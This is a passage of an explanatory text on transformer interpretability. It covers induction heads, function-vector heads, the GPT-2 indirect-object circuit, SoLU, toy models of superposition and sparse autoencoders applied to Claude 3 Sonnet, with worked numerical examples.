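Software usually stores an attention head as four grids of weights, called query, key, value and output. Elhage and colleagues multiplied these together in pairs, which would make a model much slower to run but makes it easier to understand. The query and key grids combine into W_QK, which is the grid W in the attention score xᵀWy from the previous section. The value and output grids combine into W_OV. If x_i is the residual stream at position i, then:

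```
score of position j for position i = x_iᵀ W_QK x_j
head's output at position i = sum over j of (share of attention on j) × W_OV x_j
```

W_QK determines where the head copies from, and W_OV determines what effect the copied information has. In "Israel … K", W_QK makes the head attend from "K" to "Israel", and W_OV turns that attention into a higher score for "nes". Any other token that attended equally to "Israel" would get the same increase in the score for "nes", because W_OV acts only on the position the head copies from.

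The heads in a layer also work independently of one another, though this is hard to see in the usual description of a transformer. That description combines the results of all the heads into one long list and multiplies the list by a single large matrix of weights. If two heads produce 2 and 3 and the weights are 4 and 5, the layer's output is 4 × 2 + 5 × 3 = 23. The first head contributes 8 of this and the second contributes 15, so researchers can study separately what each head adds to the residual stream.

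### From pairs of words to skip-trigrams

A transformer with no layers uses the embedding matrix W_E to turn a token into its embedding, then the unembedding matrix W_U to turn that embedding into scores for each possible next token. The product W_U W_E is a table of which token tends to follow which.

With one attention layer containing one head, the calculation becomes:

```
W_U (1 + head) W_E = W_U W_E + W_U · head · W_E
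```

The 1 stands for the residual stream, which passes through the layer unchanged. The brackets multiply out as they do with ordinary numbers, where 5 × (1 + 3) × 2 is 10 + 30. Elhage and colleagues call this path expansion, because each term follows one path from a token in the text to the score of a possible next token. A layer with 12 heads gives 13 paths, one through each head and one that bypasses them all. The expansion takes the shares of attention as given, but a researcher can record them for any particular text by running the model once.

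A path through a head involves three tokens: the one the head copies from, the one it copies to, and the one whose score changes. Elhage and colleagues call this triple a skip-trigram, such as "Israel … K → nes". Most heads in their one-layer model mainly copied. For example, if "Ralph" appeared earlier as a single token and the current token is "R", a head might attend back to "Ralph" and predict "alph".

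The weights also explained some odd mistakes. Suppose a head has learned both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". W_QK makes "in" and "at" attend to "keep", and W_OV raises the scores of "mind" and "bay" when the head attends to "keep". The head can't match each ending to its preposition, so it also raises the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found such errors.

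With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each head has a table of 2.5 billion effects on the next token. Elhage and colleagues compared understanding a one-layer model to understanding a large database, because they knew how the model worked but it held too much for anyone to keep in mind.

### What a second layer adds

In a two-layer transformer, a head in the second layer can use what a first-layer head has written to the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues call this composition. The earlier head's output can change the later head's query at the current position (Q-composition), the keys at other positions that the query is matched against (K-composition), or the values that the later head copies (V-composition).

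V-composition adds paths that run through two heads in turn. To test how much these paths mattered, the researchers recorded the model's attention shares, then ran it again with those shares fixed and the two-head paths removed, and the loss hardly changed. In this small model, composition mattered mainly because it affected where the later heads attended.

A diagram in the original paper showed K-composition with a single first-layer head as the only significant composition in the model. Elhage and colleagues later found that a bug in their software had distorted the diagram. The corrected version still shows that link, but two of the later heads also depend on a head that attends to the last several tokens. The correction doesn't change the mechanism described below, but it shows that even this toy model is more complicated than the paper had described.

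### An induction head completes "Mr Dursley"

Elhage and colleagues called the later heads in this arrangement induction heads and demonstrated them on the opening of the first Harry Potter book. In a simplified version, the text so far is "Mr Dursley made drills. He was big. Mr", which is ten tokens, counting each word or full stop as one.

In the first layer, a previous-token head copies information from each token to the one after it. The residual stream at "Dursley" now also records that the token before it was "Mr". In the second layer, the induction head at the final "Mr" gives a high score to any position whose preceding token was "Mr":

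| Position | Token before it | Score for the final "Mr" |
|---|---|---|
| Dursley | Mr | 6 |
| made | Dursley | 0 |
| drills | made | 0 |
| the other seven positions | not "Mr" | 0 |

To convert scores into shares, the head raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total, a step called softmax. Since e⁰ is 1, the share for "Dursley" is:

```
e⁶ / (e⁶ + 9 × e⁰) = 403.4 / 412.4 = 0.98
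```

The head therefore puts 98 per cent of its attention on "Dursley", and W_OV raises the score of "Dursley" as the next token. In a longer text, with 999 other tokens at 0, an attention score of 6 would give "Dursley" only 29 per cent.

The induction head's attention weights alone would give a misleading picture of this computation, because they don't show the previous-token head's part. The head pays almost no attention to the first "Mr", but it would not have attended to "Dursley" without that token. This example bears on the earlier dispute about attention as explanation.

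A one-layer model can predict "Dursley" after "Mr" only if its weights already link these particular tokens. An induction head needs no such link, so it should also work on random text. Elhage and colleagues tested this with a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, and the induction heads attended to the right places. The weights also supported this account, since both W_OV and the part of W_QK that reads from the previous-token head tended to map a token to itself, as copying and matching require. They inferred this from the high share of positive eigenvalues, which they considered strong evidence of copying but not proof.

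Other models can reach the same result differently. In GPT-2, an earlier head can find the previous "Mr" and copy its position, and the induction head then attends to the token after that position.

### A sudden change early in training

Elhage and colleagues had explained in-context learning only in toy models. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. They studied 34 models, the largest with 13 billion weights. They couldn't trace the weights as before in models with MLP layers, so they defined an induction head by its behaviour. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, an induction head attends to the token that followed the current one last time and raises that token's score.

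"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" measures in-context learning by comparing a model's loss at the 50th token of a text with its loss at the 500th. If the loss falls from 3.0 to 2.6, for example, the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th token as at the 50th, since the difference is 0.4 and e^0.4 is about 1.5.

This difference stayed below 0.15 until a model had trained on about 2.5 billion tokens, then rose abruptly to roughly 0.4 by about 5 billion tokens and stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same period, and the loss curve had a visible bump. One-layer models, which can't form ordinary induction heads, showed no such change.

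The researchers also compared predictions on the Harry Potter passage before and after the change, and found two effects that an induction head would cause. The model became much better at completing "The Dursleys", which occurs several times, and worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because "Mrs" had previously been followed by "Dursley".

Induction heads and the sudden change that coincides with their formation may still have a common cause. For instance, the model might first learn to combine layers at that point, which would allow induction heads and other mechanisms to develop together. To test this, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each position's key, the information that other positions match against, was a mixture of its own and the previous token's. A head in a single layer could then perform induction without a previous-token head. With this change, one-layer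 models also went through the sudden change, and two-layer models went through it earlier than usual.

Their strongest evidence came from removing heads from trained models. In small models without MLP layers, almost all in-context learning disappeared with the induction heads. They had no such experiments for their largest models, for which they also had only about 15 snapshots from the whole of training, so heads and learning could appear to develop together even if one came somewhat before the other. MLP layers complicate matters further, because removing a head also disrupts any computation that an MLP layer bases on its output. Olsson and colleagues graded their own evidence accordingly:

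| Claim about induction heads | Small models without MLP layers | Small models with MLP layers | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The evidence for large models came partly from examples. One head in the 13-billion-parameter model helped translate between English, French and German by attending to the word in an earlier sentence that was due to be translated next. Another worked on lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. At the colon, it put about 65 per cent of its attention on earlier lines of the same kind. Both heads also passed the test on random tokens,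 so the same mechanism might match similar meanings as well as identical tokens. But a few chosen heads can't show how much of a large model's learning works this way.

Another reason for doubt is that the score only compares how well a model predicts the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. After the change, the score was about 0.4 for both a tiny two-layer model and the one with 13 billion weights. Large models gained most of their advantage over small ones within the first ten tokens, which this comparison leaves out. The score therefore probably misses much of what made people interested in GPT-3's ability to learn from its prompt.

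Olsson and colleagues saw no evidence of the goal-directed search that Olah had worried about. This is reassuring mainly about small models, because the researchers had identified the main mechanism only in those.

### Which heads carry few-shot learning?

GPT-3 can pick up a task from a few examples, which is called few-shot learning. Given "hot: cold, tall: short, big:", a model should answer "small". Exact copying doesn't help here, because neither "big" nor "small" appears in the examples.

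*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) describes attention heads that seem to convey which task a prompt demonstrates. Researchers average the outputs of these heads over many prompts with examples of antonyms to get a function vector. When they add this vector to the residual stream for a prompt without examples, the model tends to answer with an antonym. Some of these heads also pass the random-token test for induction heads, but others fail it.

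Induction heads and function-vector heads had become rival explanations of in-context learning. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared them in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. They scored every head for induction in the usual way. To find function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers in a prompt so that the examples no longer showed the task, then replaced one head's output with its average from intact prompts. The more this raised the probability of the correct answer, the higher the head's score.

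In seven models, the top 2 per cent of heads by induction score included none of the top 2 per cent by function-vector score. But most of the leading function-vector heads still had higher induction scores than 90 per cent of all heads, and most of the leading induction heads had higher function-vector scores than 90 per cent of all heads. Removing the best induction heads will therefore remove some function-vector heads too. Yin and Steinhardt avoided this by keeping the top heads of one kind when they removed those of the other, and tested the models on 19 few-shot tasks.

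In models with more than a billion weights, removing induction heads then reduced few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads reduced it much more. On the measure that Olsson and colleagues had used, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million weights. Much of the apparent conflict with the earlier work therefore came from two meanings of "in-context learning". Model size also mattered, because in the smallest model both kinds of head were about equally important for few-shot tasks.

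Induction heads may still help few-shot learning develop. In the models whose training Yin and Steinhardt could follow, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and few-shot accuracy began to rise around then. Function-vector heads appeared at around step 16,000. Many of them had started out as strong induction heads and lost that behaviour as the new one grew, while no head changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that learning induction helps a model learn the more complex function-vector mechanism. They did not test this by preventing induction heads from forming, and some function-vector heads had never shown much induction.

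*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found the same division of labour in three more models, although induction heads mattered more in the two with unusual designs, one grown by adding layers during training and one that runs the same layers repeatedly. Induction heads are clearly important for tasks that depend on order or repetition. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) tested how well Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, recalls a list in order. The probability that it went on to the next item fell from 0.98 to 0.28 when the researchers removed 50 induction heads, but only to 0.90 when they removed 50 random ones. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights did no better than chance at predicting artificial sequences without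 their induction heads. A model with 3 billion weights did badly but still beat chance, so it must have had some other way to predict them.

*Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) built a copying component into the model. Ordinary models with 1.7 billion weights had 13 to 15 induction heads, while models of the same size with the component had only four and copied better. This suggests that ordinary models develop many of their induction heads because they have no other good way to copy.

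Neither induction heads nor function-vector heads fully explain in-context learning. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that in one small model, removing the strongest induction head hurt copying less than removing the MLP layer next to it. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) found that some heads in the function-vector group make the correct answer less likely. Researchers can now identify with fair confidence which heads a model needs to repeat a sequence. For few-shot tasks, they can identify heads that carry information about the task, but averaging those heads' outputs doesn't explain how the model inferred the task from its examples, such as working out from three word pairs that it should give antonyms.

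### Tracing a sentence through GPT-2

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how a model in real use carries out one small task from beginning to end. They gave GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads, sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. Over 100,000 such sentences, the model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3 per cent of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

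The researchers used activation patching to find the heads responsible. Suppose "Mary" leads "John" by 3.5 points in an ordinary run. They run the model again on the same sentence with three unrelated names, so that no name occurs twice, and save the output of one head. They then insert this output into the ordinary run. If the lead drops to 1.5, the head's original output must have carried information that added 2 points to the lead.

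A head can affect the answer directly or by changing what later heads do. Wang and colleagues therefore developed path patching, which inserts the saved output only along chosen routes. They began with the heads that affected the final scores directly, then looked for the heads that affected those, and so worked backwards through the model. They found 26 heads of seven kinds:

| Kind of head | What it does in the example |
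|---|---|
| Previous-token | Records at "went" that "John" came before it |
| Induction | At the second "John", attends to "went" and signals that "John" is a repeat |
| Duplicate-token | At the second "John", attends to the first and sends the same signal |
| S-inhibition | At "to", passes this signal on, which turns the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover | At "to", attends to "Mary" and raises its score |
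| Negative name mover | Lowers the score of the name it attends to |
| Backup name mover | Takes over if the name movers are missing |

Together the heads carry out a three-step algorithm: find all the names, discard any that occur twice, and output the one that is left. Unexpectedly, the induction heads help mark a name as repeated, rather than predicting the next word as one does in the Dursley example.

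Wang and colleagues also tested what this signal contains by replacing the output of the induction and duplicate-token heads with output from other sentences. When the first "John" stood in a different place in those sentences, Mary's lead shrank almost as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads. When the sentences had different names in the same places, the lead hardly changed. These heads therefore mainly pass on the position of the first "John" rather than the name itself.

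### How complete is the circuit?

Wang and colleagues next switched off every head outside the circuit by replacing its output with its average over sentences with three unrelated names. They did not set the output to zero because that can disrupt later layers that rely on its usual value. The correct name's lead fell by only 0.46, so the circuit alone achieved 87 per cent of the full model's performance.

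This result is weaker than it sounds, because a model may have backup components that a circuit can leave out and still perform well on its own. When the researchers removed all the name movers from GPT-2, the correct name's lead over the other name dropped by only 5 per cent, as eight backup heads made up for most of the loss. Yet a simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the full model's performance, closer than the circuit that included them.

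Wang and colleagues therefore tested completeness more strictly by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and checking whether the two still performed alike. The two did when the removed heads were chosen at random or were all the heads of one kind. But when a program searched for the most damaging combinations, it found some that made the circuit and the model differ by 3.09, nearly as much as the original lead. The simpler circuit did about as badly under this search. Most of these combinations mixed several kinds of head and had no obvious interpretation, so the model must contain other routes to the answer that the three-step algorithm doesn't describe.

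The analysis also left out the MLP layers. GPT-2 could still do the task after losing any single MLP layer other than the first, but it failed after losing all the later ones together. Wang and colleagues also did not explain what makes the S-inhibition heads attend where they do.

The test sentences came from only 15 templates. In a note added to the 2021 paper in February 2023, Olah described the circuit as complex but pointed out that Wang and colleagues had analysed it "on a narrow sub-distribution". They had themselves tested one variation outside it. They reasoned that if the model relies on repetition to rule out "John", repeating "Mary" should confuse it. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model preferred the wrong name 23 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. An extra sentence about John had no such effect. They admitted that someone could have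 thought of these sentences without knowing about the circuit. They also noticed that the S-inhibition heads now attended to the second "Mary" too, which their account did not cover.

The task remains a standard test case. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) used it to study the sentences GPT-2 gets wrong, and reports that the model is about 80 per cent accurate. Wang and colleagues' figure of 99.3 per cent is probably higher because they only checked whether GPT-2 rated "Mary" as more likely than "John", while a stricter score requires "Mary" to be more likely than every other token.

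The GPT-2 circuit is a different kind of circuit from the curve circuit in InceptionV1. The curve circuit is made of features, such as a curve at a certain angle, connected by weights that researchers could read and then write by hand. The GPT-2 circuit is made of whole attention heads, and Wang and colleagues worked out what these do mostly by intervening on them and watching where they attend. They acknowledged that this definition of a circuit is coarser than the one Olah's group had used. They also did not rebuild the heads from scratch, so their circuit has not passed the test that made the account of curve detectors so convincing. But it runs from the words of a sentence to the model's answer, while the curve circuit stops far short of the image's label. The induction heads in the toy models are closer to the curve circuit, because Elhage and colleagues could read the algorithm from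 the weights, though only because those models had no MLP layers.

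## Why are single neurons in language models hard to interpret, and what replaced them?

The circuits described so far consist almost entirely of attention heads, and Elhage and colleagues called their lack of progress with MLP layers a major weakness of their 2021 work. MLP layers hold two-thirds of a transformer's weights. Because attention heads exchange information with these layers, researchers could only partly study the remaining third.

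Elhage and colleagues struggled even to form hypotheses about most MLP neurons in language models. The exceptions were neurons about 5 per cent of the way through a model, which often responded to groups of short phrases with similar meanings. In theory, MLP neurons should be fairly easy to read, because their activation function (the step, such as ReLU, that turns a neuron's total input into its activation) encourages features to line up with single neurons. But in a February 2023 update, Olah cited evidence from Black and others that typical neurons in language models are polysemantic, and was relieved that other people had found the same. The update also lists a single neuron for the word "an" as a discovery, whereas Olah's group believed it could read thousands of neurons in InceptionV1.

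### An activation function designed for readable neurons

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried changing the network instead of the method of studying it. In an ordinary MLP layer, each neuron's activation depends only on its own total. In their version, called SoLU, the neurons compete. Softmax, which turns attention scores into shares, here turns the neurons' totals into shares, and each neuron's activation is its total multiplied by its share. For a layer of four neurons, this gives approximately:

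| Totals | Activations after SoLU |
|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (4, 0, 0, 0) |
| (4, 1, 4, 1) | (2, 0, 2, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) |

A feature with its own neuron passes through almost unchanged, while a feature spread evenly over four neurons shrinks to a quarter of its size. Training therefore favors giving each feature its own neuron.

SoLU alone made models perform like ordinary ones that were 30 to 50 per cent smaller. Adding a normalisation step after it restored the lost performance. The researchers trained models with up to 64 layers and about 50 billion weights, and each performed about as well as an ordinary model of the same size.

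To test whether the neurons had become easier to interpret, three of the researchers rated 60 random neurons from each of ten models, without knowing which kind of model each neuron came from. They spent a minute or two per neuron looking at about 20 pieces of text that strongly activated it. They counted a neuron as interpretable if a single rule, such as "any phrase relating to music", explained at least 80 per cent of its strongest activations.

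| Size of model | Readable neurons, ordinary model | Readable neurons, SoLU model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 40 layers | about 35% | about 60% |
| 64 layers | 33% | 42% |

The researchers didn't know why the gain shrank in the largest model. Its neurons seemed to represent more sophisticated concepts, which a rater might not recognise in two minutes. Part of the gain came from the normalisation step, since a 16-layer model with that step but without SoLU scored about halfway between the standard model and the SoLU model.

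The 35 per cent figure for ordinary language models and the 30 per cent or so for InceptionV1 (about 3,000 of 10,000 neurons) measure different things. Olah's group counted the neurons it felt it understood after years of work, while the raters only had to come up with a plausible guess. The similar percentages therefore don't show whether neurons are harder to read in language models, and the belief that they are rests mainly on the experience of people who had tried to read both.

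SoLU did help the researchers explore MLP layers they had previously failed to understand. Neurons in early layers often assembled tokens into meaningful units. Three of them responded to the word "die", one in German, one in Dutch and one in Afrikaans, but none responded to it in English. Middle layers had more abstract neurons, including one that responded to numbers when they counted people. Neurons in late layers often turned words back into tokens. For example, one responded to "st" and made "rag" more likely to come next, as part of writing "stragglers".

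### How features hid in small activations

The normalisation step that restored performance also undid some of what SoLU was meant to achieve. It subtracts the average activation and divides by the standard deviation, which removes differences in overall size. For example, a feature might be spread over the first two of four neurons, with the other two receiving inputs of 0. If the first two each receive an input of 4, SoLU gives about (2, 2, 0, 0), and if they each receive 1, it gives about (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0). Normalisation turns both into (1, 1, −1, −1). A feature that looks negligible before this step can therefore have its full effect afterwards.

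Elhage and colleagues checked about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", especially in descriptions of body parts. After normalisation, its weak activations were much more likely to come from unrelated text. The test was informal because the person sorting the examples knew which were which, but the researchers thought the effect was too striking to be due to bias. SoLU made some features easier to read and probably made others harder to find, so anyone who looked only at the readable neurons might wrongly conclude that they had found every feature.

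Further experiments also made the researchers lose confidence in their rating method. They had hoped that a neuron with one meaning at its strongest activations would usually have one meaning overall, but they came to doubt this, particularly for models designed to make strong activations appear to have a single meaning.

These disappointing results still gave a clue to why neurons are hard to interpret. Performance fell when SoLU discouraged the model from spreading features over several neurons, and recovered when normalisation let it do so again. We would expect this if the model benefits from sharing neurons among features, as the superposition hypothesis proposes.

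### Five features in two dimensions

Nobody knows the full list of features in a language model, so nobody can check directly whether it stores more of them than it has neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, avoided this problem by inventing the features themselves. Each input x was a list of numbers, one per feature. A feature was usually 0, meaning absent, and otherwise had a random value between 0 and 1. The network had to squeeze this list into a shorter one, h, and then recover it:

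```
h  = Wx
x' = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)
```

The shorter list represents each feature as a direction, given by one column of W. Multiplying h by Wᵀ recovers the features by measuring how far h points along each direction, and b is a list of learned constants called biases. Training penalised the squared difference between x and x', weighting errors on important features more heavily.

A network with one dimension can store two features by representing one as +1 and the other as −1. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, so the network can recover each feature without disturbing the other. This fails only when both features are present, because they cancel.

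Five features in two dimensions work similarly. The trained network arranges their directions as a regular pentagon, with 72 degrees between neighbours. To keep the sums simple, let each direction have length 1. When one feature is present, its neighbours each register cos 72°, or about 0.31, although they are absent. The other two features register cos 144°, about −0.81, which ReLU removes. A bias of −0.31 removes the false readings from the neighbours as well:

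| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Only feature 1 present** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| WᵀWx | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| After bias and ReLU | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Features 1 and 3 present** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| WᵀWx | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| After bias and ReLU | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only feature 1 is present, the network identifies it correctly. The bias also lowers the feature's value from 1 to 0.69, but longer directions can correct this. With a length of about 1.2 and a bias of −0.45, feature 1 comes out as 1 and every other feature as 0.

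The arrangement fails when features 1 and 3, which aren't neighbours, are present together. Their directions partly cancel, and what remains points towards feature 2, which lies between them. The output then contains only feature 2, which is absent from the input. The model can still recover two neighbouring features, such as 1 and 2, because each has a value of 1.31 before the bias and 1 after it.

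Superposition therefore helps only if features rarely occur together. If each of the five features is present in 5 per cent of inputs, independently of the others, two or more occur together in about 2 per cent of inputs. If each is present in half of inputs, that figure rises to 81 per cent. When features are that common, the network does better by giving the two most important ones a dimension each and ignoring the rest. Elhage and colleagues found that trained networks did this. Without ReLU, a network never gains by storing more features than it has dimensions, however rare the features are.

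Many features of text are very rare. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that language models store information about people with only modest public profiles, including some of the paper's authors, who presumably come up less than once in a million tokens. A model that gave each such person a neuron would leave those neurons idle almost all the time. This rarity may be why neurons are harder to interpret in language models than in InceptionV1, but the toy model can't confirm it, because nothing in its design is specific to text or transformers. InceptionV1 also has neurons that respond to both cars and dogs.

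Elhage and colleagues also trained a network with 40 neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 numbers, which would take 200 neurons if each number had its own pair. When most of the inputs were zero, the network handled more of them than it could have without sharing neurons. Many of its neurons had one main feature and several minor ones. The strongest activations of such a neuron come almost entirely from its main feature, and the weaker ones come from a mixture. The same pattern had misled people who judged neurons in language models by the examples that activated them most.

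### Why the researchers stopped trying to prevent it

If superposition makes neurons hard to read, researchers can either train models without it or find the feature directions after training. They initially preferred to prevent it. In a toy model, a penalty on the size of the activations prevents superposition but makes the model perform worse.

Elhage and colleagues thought a different architecture might reduce that drawback. Superposition lets a model use fewer neurons, but the main constraint on running a model is computation. A mixture-of-experts model divides its neurons into blocks and runs only a few blocks for each token, so neurons for German, for example, needn't run on French text. Such a model can have many more neurons with the same amount of computation, so it should need less superposition.

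Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) report in *Towards Monosemanticity* that attempts to train models whose neurons each had a single meaning failed even without superposition. They went as far as training models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, so no feature could be spread over several neurons, but the neurons still had several unrelated meanings.

Bricken and colleagues explain why training can give a neuron more than one meaning, using a model with a single neuron that is either on or off. Four equally common features, A, B, C and D, each call for a different next token. If the neuron responds only to A, the model always predicts the right token for A but has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, so its average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron responds to both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens, and its loss is ln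 2, or about 0.69. Training favours the neuron with two meanings because its loss is lower. Bricken and colleagues concluded that changing the architecture couldn't produce a language model in which every neuron has a single meaning.

### How a sparse autoencoder separates features

The remaining approach was to find the features in an already trained model. A sparse autoencoder is a small, separate network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large set, without changing the model. The idea comes from sparse coding, which neuroscientists developed in the 1990s.

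```
encoder:   f  = ReLU(W_e (x − b_d) + b_e)
decoder:   x̂  = b_d + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + f_3 d_3 + …
loss:      ‖x − x̂‖² + λ (f_1 + f_2 + f_3 + …)
```

Here x is the list of activations at one token. The encoder computes how strongly each feature is present, and the decoder reconstructs x by adding up the features' directions, d_1, d_2 and so on, each of length 1 and scaled by these strengths. The biases b_d and b_e are learned constants. The first part of the loss penalises reconstruction errors, and the second penalises the total strength of the features, weighted by λ.

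The pentagon shows why the second part is necessary. If the activations consist of direction 1 alone, an autoencoder could describe them as one unit of feature 1, or as 1.62 units each of features 2 and 5, which add up to the same point. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the total strength is 1 for the first and 3.24 for the second, so training favours the first.

This preference can also give the wrong answer. If features 1 and 3 are both present, their sum equals 0.62 units of feature 2. Training would favor that description over the correct one because its total activity is 0.62 instead of 2. A real model has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, which leaves far more room between directions. But a sparse autoencoder still relies on the assumption that the explanation with the least total activity is the right one.

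Bricken and colleagues chose a sparse autoencoder over more powerful methods partly because those methods might recover features that the model couldn't access. A sparse autoencoder resembles an MLP layer, so it should be about as good at separating features as the model is.

### From 512 neurons to 34 million features

Bricken and colleagues tried the method on a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. One of those neurons responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features on the neurons' activations at 8 billion tokens, and studied one with 4,096 features most closely. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), which appeared a month earlier, describes a similar approach that another group developed independently.

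Some features were easy to test because they corresponded to a clearly defined set of tokens, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences. For these, the researchers could calculate how much more likely such tokens became as the feature's activation rose. They also looked at how each feature affected the model's predictions. The autoencoder had been trained only to reconstruct activations, without information about predictions, so a sensible effect on them was independent evidence that the feature played a meaningful role in the model. The researchers argued that the typical feature was interpretable and easier to understand than a neuron. But they could not find a satisfactory single metric for whether an autoencoder was working.

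A model with one layer is a long way from a commercial chatbot. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, the middle-sized model that Anthropic was then selling. They used the residual stream halfway through the model, where they expected to find abstract features, and trained three autoencoders:

| Features | Share that never activated in 10 million tokens | Features that did activate |
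|---|---|---|
| 1 million | about 2% | about 1 million |
| 4 million | about 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 34 million | about 65% | about 12 million |

On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a given token, which in the largest autoencoder is less than one feature in 100,000. The reconstructions accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variation in the activations.

The best-known feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. To test this, the researchers sampled about 1,000 pieces of text across the feature's range of activation and had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well each matched the description. The strongest activations came essentially only from references to the bridge, while weaker ones also came from mentions of other bridges and tourist attractions. The feature also responded to photographs of the bridge, although the autoencoder had been trained only on text.

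Sampling the whole range avoids judging a feature only by its top examples. However, Templeton and colleagues chose this feature and three others for detailed testing because they had straightforward interpretations, and said the four weren't typical. The rating also checks only whether the bridge is mentioned when the feature is active, so it wouldn't reveal if the feature were inactive for half of all mentions of the bridge.

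### Do the features belong to the model?

Sparse autoencoders quickly became popular, and researchers began to ask whether the features these autoencoders found were the ones the model used. Barez and colleagues' 2026 list of the method's failures includes the fact that features can change with an autoencoder's random starting values. If two autoencoders trained on the same activations find different features, at least one can't have found the complete list of the model's units.

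One possible defence is that both lists are correct but divide things up differently. The SoLU researchers had already found a neuron for hexadecimal numbers in a small model, and separate neurons for particular characters in its place in larger models. Bricken and colleagues also saw features split as they made their autoencoders larger. They found some of the same features in different models, which suggested that features were more than an accident of one training run. But they left open whether a model is actually made of features or whether features are a convenient description of it.

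This defence undermines Elhage and colleagues' reason for wanting to overcome superposition, which was to let researchers list every feature in a model and so notice dangers that nobody had thought to look for. If the list depends on the autoencoder's size and random starting values, researchers can't be sure that a feature missing from the list is missing from the model.

Sparse autoencoders also produce readable features from networks with random weights. Some saliency maps failed a similar randomisation test. The features may reflect structure that text has before any model processes it. For example, a network with random weights still gives every occurrence of "die" the same embedding, so an autoencoder could find a readable feature for that word without revealing anything the network had learned.

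Readability alone is therefore poor evidence that the model uses a feature. Evidence that a feature affects the model's predictions is harder to dismiss, because a random network has no sensible predictions to influence. The Golden Gate Bridge feature's response to photographs of the bridge is also hard to dismiss, because nothing in a random network would link a picture of the bridge to its name.

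Other critics asked whether the features were useful. If they were the model's real units, they ought to make it easier to detect a property such as harmful intent in a prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues and a team at Google DeepMind both compared sparse autoencoders with simple probes in 2025, and the probes did better. One likely reason is that a probe can use all the information in the activations, whereas a classifier built on an autoencoder's features can use only what the autoencoder preserves. The autoencoders trained on Claude 3 Sonnet lost up to 35 per cent of the variation in its activations.

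Defenders of autoencoders can reply that the comparison favours probes, because someone training a probe has already decided what to look for and collected labelled examples of it. An autoencoder needs no labels and may turn up something unexpected. That is an advantage for exploration, but it is no reason to prefer an autoencoder when the property is known in advance, as it is in many practical uses.

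### Where the method stands in 2026

Researchers still use sparse autoencoders. Barez and colleagues give them a central place in their survey and compare many variants, but also discuss features that never activate, duplicate one another or split. The method also works on image networks, where a sparse autoencoder found the missing curve detectors in InceptionV1.

Tracing how a model computes its features is harder than identifying them. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) point out that a single feature usually combines a very large number of neurons, each with its own activation function, so a circuit through an MLP layer can become too large to study. Their alternative, the transcoder, learns to compute the layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing its activations.

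Some researchers have also returned to the idea of training models that are easier to interpret. The Alignment Forum post *weight sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes language models trained so that most of their weights are zero. SoLU, by contrast, affected how many neurons were strongly active at once but left them all connected. Someone tracing the inputs of a neuron that reads from 1,000 entries of the residual stream has 1,000 weights to consider, but only ten if the rest are zero.

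The resulting circuits consist of individual neurons and single channels within attention heads, whereas the circuit for "Mary" and "John" in GPT-2 was made of whole heads. They also describe what the model does in general, not just on one text, and many are simple enough to draw in full on a whiteboard. In these respects they resemble the curve circuit in InceptionV1 more than most language model circuits do.

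But researchers can't apply the method to an existing model. They have to train a new one from scratch, and understanding the new model doesn't explain the one people are using. One reader of the post also asked how the approach would scale, since a model's high-level goals presumably involve far more than the two neurons and two attention channels of a small circuit.

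## Can researchers tell why a language model gave an answer, and does that make it safer?

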